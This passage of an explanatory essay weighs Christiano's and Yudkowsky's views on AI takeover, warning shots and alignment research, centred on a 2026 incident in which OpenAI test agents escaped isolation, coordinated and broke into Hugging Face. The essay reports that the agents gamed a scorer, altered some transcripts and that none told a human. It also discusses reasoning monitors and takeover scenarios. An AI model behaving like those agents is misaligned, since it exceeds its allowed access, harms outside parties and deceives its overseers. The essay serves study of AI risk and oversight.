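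Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat the details of their story as a forecast either. *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to the book, says the scenario "isn't a prediction". *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that they set it close to the present mainly because that made it easier to write. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* calls the story's pace ["especially slow and comprehensible"] and says Sable could plausibly have gone straight to superintelligence if Galvanic had told it to improve itself.

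They also sketch other ways the story could have started. In one, AI progresses gradually and spreads through more and more of the economy. The systems often do things nobody quite intended, but people find patches and things mostly go fine. Then, on an ordinary day, the world passes the point at which AIs acting together could cut humans out if they tried. This is very close to what Christiano wrote in 2019. Yudkowsky is evidently much more confident about the outcome than about what the world will look like before then.

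### Losing control without a coup

In all of these stories, AI systems eventually turn against people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control without that happening. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, that need disappears, and voting and consumer choice may not be enough to keep governments and companies serving people. A state that gets its revenue from AI has less reason to keep its citizens happy, much as some oil states can ignore theirs.

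This resembles the "whimper" in *What failure looks like*, but Kulveit and colleagues emphasize institutions more. Their argument could hold even if every AI did what its owner asked, because the owners would still compete with one another.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and lost trust weaken society until a shock causes a collapse that it can't recover from. The nanotech strike is decisive, while gradual disempowerment is mostly accumulative. Christiano's "bang" is a mixture, in which years of growing dependence make an abrupt takeover possible.

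One objection to gradual disempowerment is that people with loyal, very capable AIs could ask them whether they were losing control and what to do about it. They would be much better informed than any earlier society in decline, so the process would continue only if they couldn't act on the advice. In 2019, Christiano gave one reason they might be unable to, writing that states that seriously slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. This is less convincing if one country, or a small group of them, has a large enough lead to slow down safely. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires competition to stay fierce for a long time.

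Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued in 2025 that even a smooth takeoff with fairly nice AIs would probably leave most biological humans dead within a few decades, unless the safeguards were extremely good. People would be a shrinking part of an economy that changed faster than they could follow, and they would have less and less to bargain with. A few decades is a long time in this debate, and much could go right during those years.

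Christiano had also told Filan that an AI-run civilisation might go through centuries' worth of change in a couple of years, including a destructive nuclear war that would otherwise have been hundreds of years away. The war might come after many generations of the AIs' own history, but to humans it would look as though their AI had started a nuclear war almost as soon as they had built it.

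## Would there be warning shots, and what should be done differently?

If weaker AI had already transformed the world, there ought to be plenty of warning shots, meaning AI failures that are visible and alarming but recoverable. Companies, laboratories and armies would be using many systems that could do harm but couldn't take over. Some would have bad goals and poor judgement, and those that were only fairly good at deception would sometimes try it and get caught.

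In Yudkowsky's view, AI would spend little time at this clumsy stage, and a system that could kill everyone would have strong reason to avoid raising the alarm first. Christiano's view of the world before a takeover therefore offers more hope of warnings, though they might not do much good.

### Why warnings might not help

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says there may be no "fire alarm" for dangerous AI. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late. He calls it wishful thinking to answer a story of doom by saying we wouldn't let that happen. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and Covid made him less confident.

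Yudkowsky points to Covid too, and Soares spelled out the argument in 2022. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. If governments couldn't agree after that to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, Soares didn't expect them to agree about AI, a much harder case. The United States has since banned federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, though others may still do it, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). The ban is a real but partial response, and it took years. Christiano thinks AI might go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable in only months.

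John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people may never see the failures. Developers train models partly on human approval, so training makes bad behaviour less likely when somebody notices it, but leaves it alone or even rewards it when nobody does. After enough rounds, the remaining problems are the ones people can't see. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI for a simple fusion generator and gets a design that works, but never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb.

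Wentworth's argument is strongest when developers judge a model only by its results. They are better off if they have some other evidence about what the model is doing and avoid training on that evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident with METR, which evaluates AI models. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

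The agents were cheating on a test, not trying to take over the world. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. Within four hours they had found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, but they judged that the automated scorer might detect this. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The break-in was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to avoid.

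OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how long this went unnoticed. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and other agents reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how much this mattered. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day, Forlini reports, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found that its agents were the intruders.

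OpenAI took about a week to discover the attack, and nearly eight weeks to understand what its staff had first seen in May. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, some of the agents refused to take part, but none told a human.

The incident fits Christiano's expectation that AI too weak to take over would fail in alarming ways first. It also gives Yudkowsky reason to distrust the people receiving the warning. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, complained that OpenAI admitted only part of the truth at the end of July, and that the public didn't learn until August how much worse things had been. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have been surprised. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that when something like this happens,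 Yudkowsky usually answers that he has imagined it too many times for it to affect him.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but people disagreed about what it was a warning of. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, cautioned in July that OpenAI might not have given some of the models any alignment training, in which case the incident couldn't show that such training fails. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to a viral description of the agents as secret AI "civilizations". He quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that companies must massively improve their testing but thought the language was misleading.

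Others found the limited damage reassuring. Alexander compared this to deciding that your cancer isn't serious because the first symptom is a mild cough.

The evidence for Wentworth's argument is mixed. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. But the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and much of it was incriminating. OpenAI concluded that its system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running during these tests. Beth Barnes of METR praised OpenAI for not training its models to produce innocent-looking reasoning, since such training might only teach them to hide their bad ideas. Developers can apparently keep some problems visible if they don't train away the evidence.

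### What the warning changed

OpenAI's response slowed its own work. It locked away the model that had led the attack and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company also began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models during training and testing. When the most serious alerts arrive, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of the incident and partly because of the capabilities of its forthcoming model, Astra.

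Other organisations soon reported similar failures, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases of its models intruding on real companies. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of its own 122 runs. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to look, or at least to publish. On 27 August, more than 100 companies signed a call that OpenAI had helped to organise for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but they made no binding commitments.

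Several members of Congress explicitly cited the incident:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, under which large developers would have to be able to shut their models down.
- Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, and Greg Casar, who led them, called the answers insufficient.
- Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.
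- Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and called OpenAI's decision to continue testing "reckless".

The incident's role in some of the other events that summer is less clear. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Alexander described the letter as a landmark that several organisations had been working towards, so the incident may have helped it along without causing it. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on safety frameworks and incident reporting, appeared at about the same time as the Kill Switch Act. It was still not law in early December (Transformer, December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and a poll found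 half of Americans worried that AI would end the human race. The timing alone doesn't show that the incident caused either.

There were also signs of indifference. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress shortly after the attack became public. When reporters asked whether it had come up, he said "Not really".

The warning got a leading company to stop some of its most important work, which is more than a complete pessimist would have predicted. But the company decided what to stop and for how long, and Congress had mostly asked questions and proposed laws. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), a post by someone who makes videos about AI safety, describes the problem fairly. The author could now imagine laws and coalitions forming in response, but thought this could easily be "far, far too slow".

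### The first critical try

Even a good response to a warning shot is a response to a system that couldn't take over. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that alignment must work the first time a system is able to take over, but they disagree about how much people can learn from earlier failures.

Christiano thinks experiments and failures before the first critical try can teach researchers a lot about alignment. Researchers can already produce alignment failures on a small scale, and they have standards for understanding the inner workings of AI that they can't yet meet, so they can make progress with ordinary research methods. They can also study in advance how an AI might behave well just to deceive its developers. Christiano thinks the need to succeed on the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder, because a company can ignore this research and still build AGI, but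 he doesn't think it makes the scientific problem much harder.

Yudkowsky restated his side in 2025, in the comments on an essay published by MIRI. He imagined a city raising a dragon that would one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Whether the dragon took a day or a decade to grow up, the city would have to apply what it learned from a harmless baby to a deadly adult, and it would get one attempt. He then supposed that two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. If researchers notice 12 of them early and foresee six more, nobody has prepared for the remaining six.

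Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky had shown only that the two stages differ, not that safety methods will probably fail in the second. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia, he argued, so someone has to explain which differences matter and why. He agreed that one difference is important, because it would be foolish to assume that AIs that behaved well when they had no chance of seizing power would still do so once they had one.

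This is a good answer to the general argument, but the case he accepted matters most in a takeover. Gradual progress makes each step smaller and gives researchers more chances to check their methods, but they still can't safely test in advance what happens when AI first becomes able to take over.

### Pivotal acts and ordinary policy

Yudkowsky calls a single action that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI a "pivotal act". His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI, though he says in *AGI Ruin* that he wouldn't really do this. He argues that an AI too limited to be dangerous would also be too limited to stop everyone else, unless people could do the job without it.

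Christiano thinks it is a mistake to look for a pivotal act. Aligned AI systems could reduce the danger a little at a time by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly and using up resources that an unaligned AI would need to grow. This approach makes more sense in the future he expects, where many useful systems exist before any of them can take over. If one laboratory suddenly had the only powerful AI in an otherwise normal world, a pivotal act would be easier to justify.

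He also objects to Yudkowsky's examples on political grounds. Many of them require a laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it for something modest, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a company to take over the world in secret, and how forcefully states would respond. He admits that persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

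Yudkowsky has since moved towards ordinary policy. In their 2025 book, he and Soares call for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, and Alexander gives him some credit for making the idea of a pause respectable. But the two camps still judge partial progress differently. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the employees' letter made good plans much more likely, enough to raise humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points, while Soares, in Alexander's summary, thought the letter did too little and came too late.

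### Can AI help with alignment research?

If AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, people might use it to make later systems safe. Christiano expects that AI able to double the speed of AI research would also greatly speed up alignment research. He thinks humans could check its work, because in almost every field it is much easier to verify a good idea than to come up with one. Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify the proposals that matter. Christiano concedes that AI help doesn't guarantee a solution, since AIs might fail to solve alignment just as humans had. But he argues that alignment research needn't fall behind as AI research speeds up.

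This assumes that AI does the research honestly. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents that attacked Hugging Face put nearly all their effort into convincing the scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately. According to Axios, the agents also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. An AI that treated alignment research the same way would produce work that looked sound whether or not it was. Checking it would be harder than Christiano suggests, because people would have to look for deliberate concealment as well as mistakes.

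The outside researchers had six days to investigate and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to make sense of it. According to Axios, one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", and the agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong, so the researchers couldn't simply trust the results.

### Does it matter who is right?

One commenter on the 2021 debates didn't understand why the disagreement mattered, since both men thought alignment was very hard and that companies should work much harder on it. To the commenter, they seemed to differ mainly about what the world would look like shortly before the end, and knowing that might help with picking stocks but wouldn't obviously change anyone's research. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky's view puts more weight on foresight and on small groups of exceptional researchers,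 while Christiano's puts more on experiments, governments and warning shots that bring others into the field.

Shlegeris made a stronger case in 2022 that takeoff speed changes what safety work involves. If takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it already is, so the few people who worry about it must do most of the alignment research themselves. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems will have alignment problems too, and companies will spend heavily on fixing them. In that case, he argued, people who worry about takeover should look for the parts of the problem companies will neglect.

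OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident looks like the second case, since it moved staff onto security and alignment after its own models' behavior embarrassed it. Companies have less reason to expose their failures to outsiders. METR has called for the kind of neglected work Shlegeris had in mind. It has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

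The argument came up again in responses to MIRI's 2025 essay, which claimed that AI usually far surpasses humans at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. Critics pointed out that this was false of chess, mathematics and writing code. They said that if AIs of roughly human ability exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world. A defender asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion. One critic answered that it made the question much more complicated, and that after working through it he thought a takeover was three times less likely.

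Another defender said the real choice was between improving the odds within such a window and trying to bring about a pause. This defender also thought that people planning for the window were far too confident about what it would look like. The critics replied that the argument should include the window even if it doesn't change the advice. In their analogy, someone who expects an invasion of America and wants a larger army whichever coast it reaches still shouldn't announce that it will come in the east.

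A threefold reduction in risk would matter a great deal. If the risk fell from 90% to 30%, for example, the case for a pause would still be excellent. It would also make much more sense to prepare to use those three years well, in case the pause never came.
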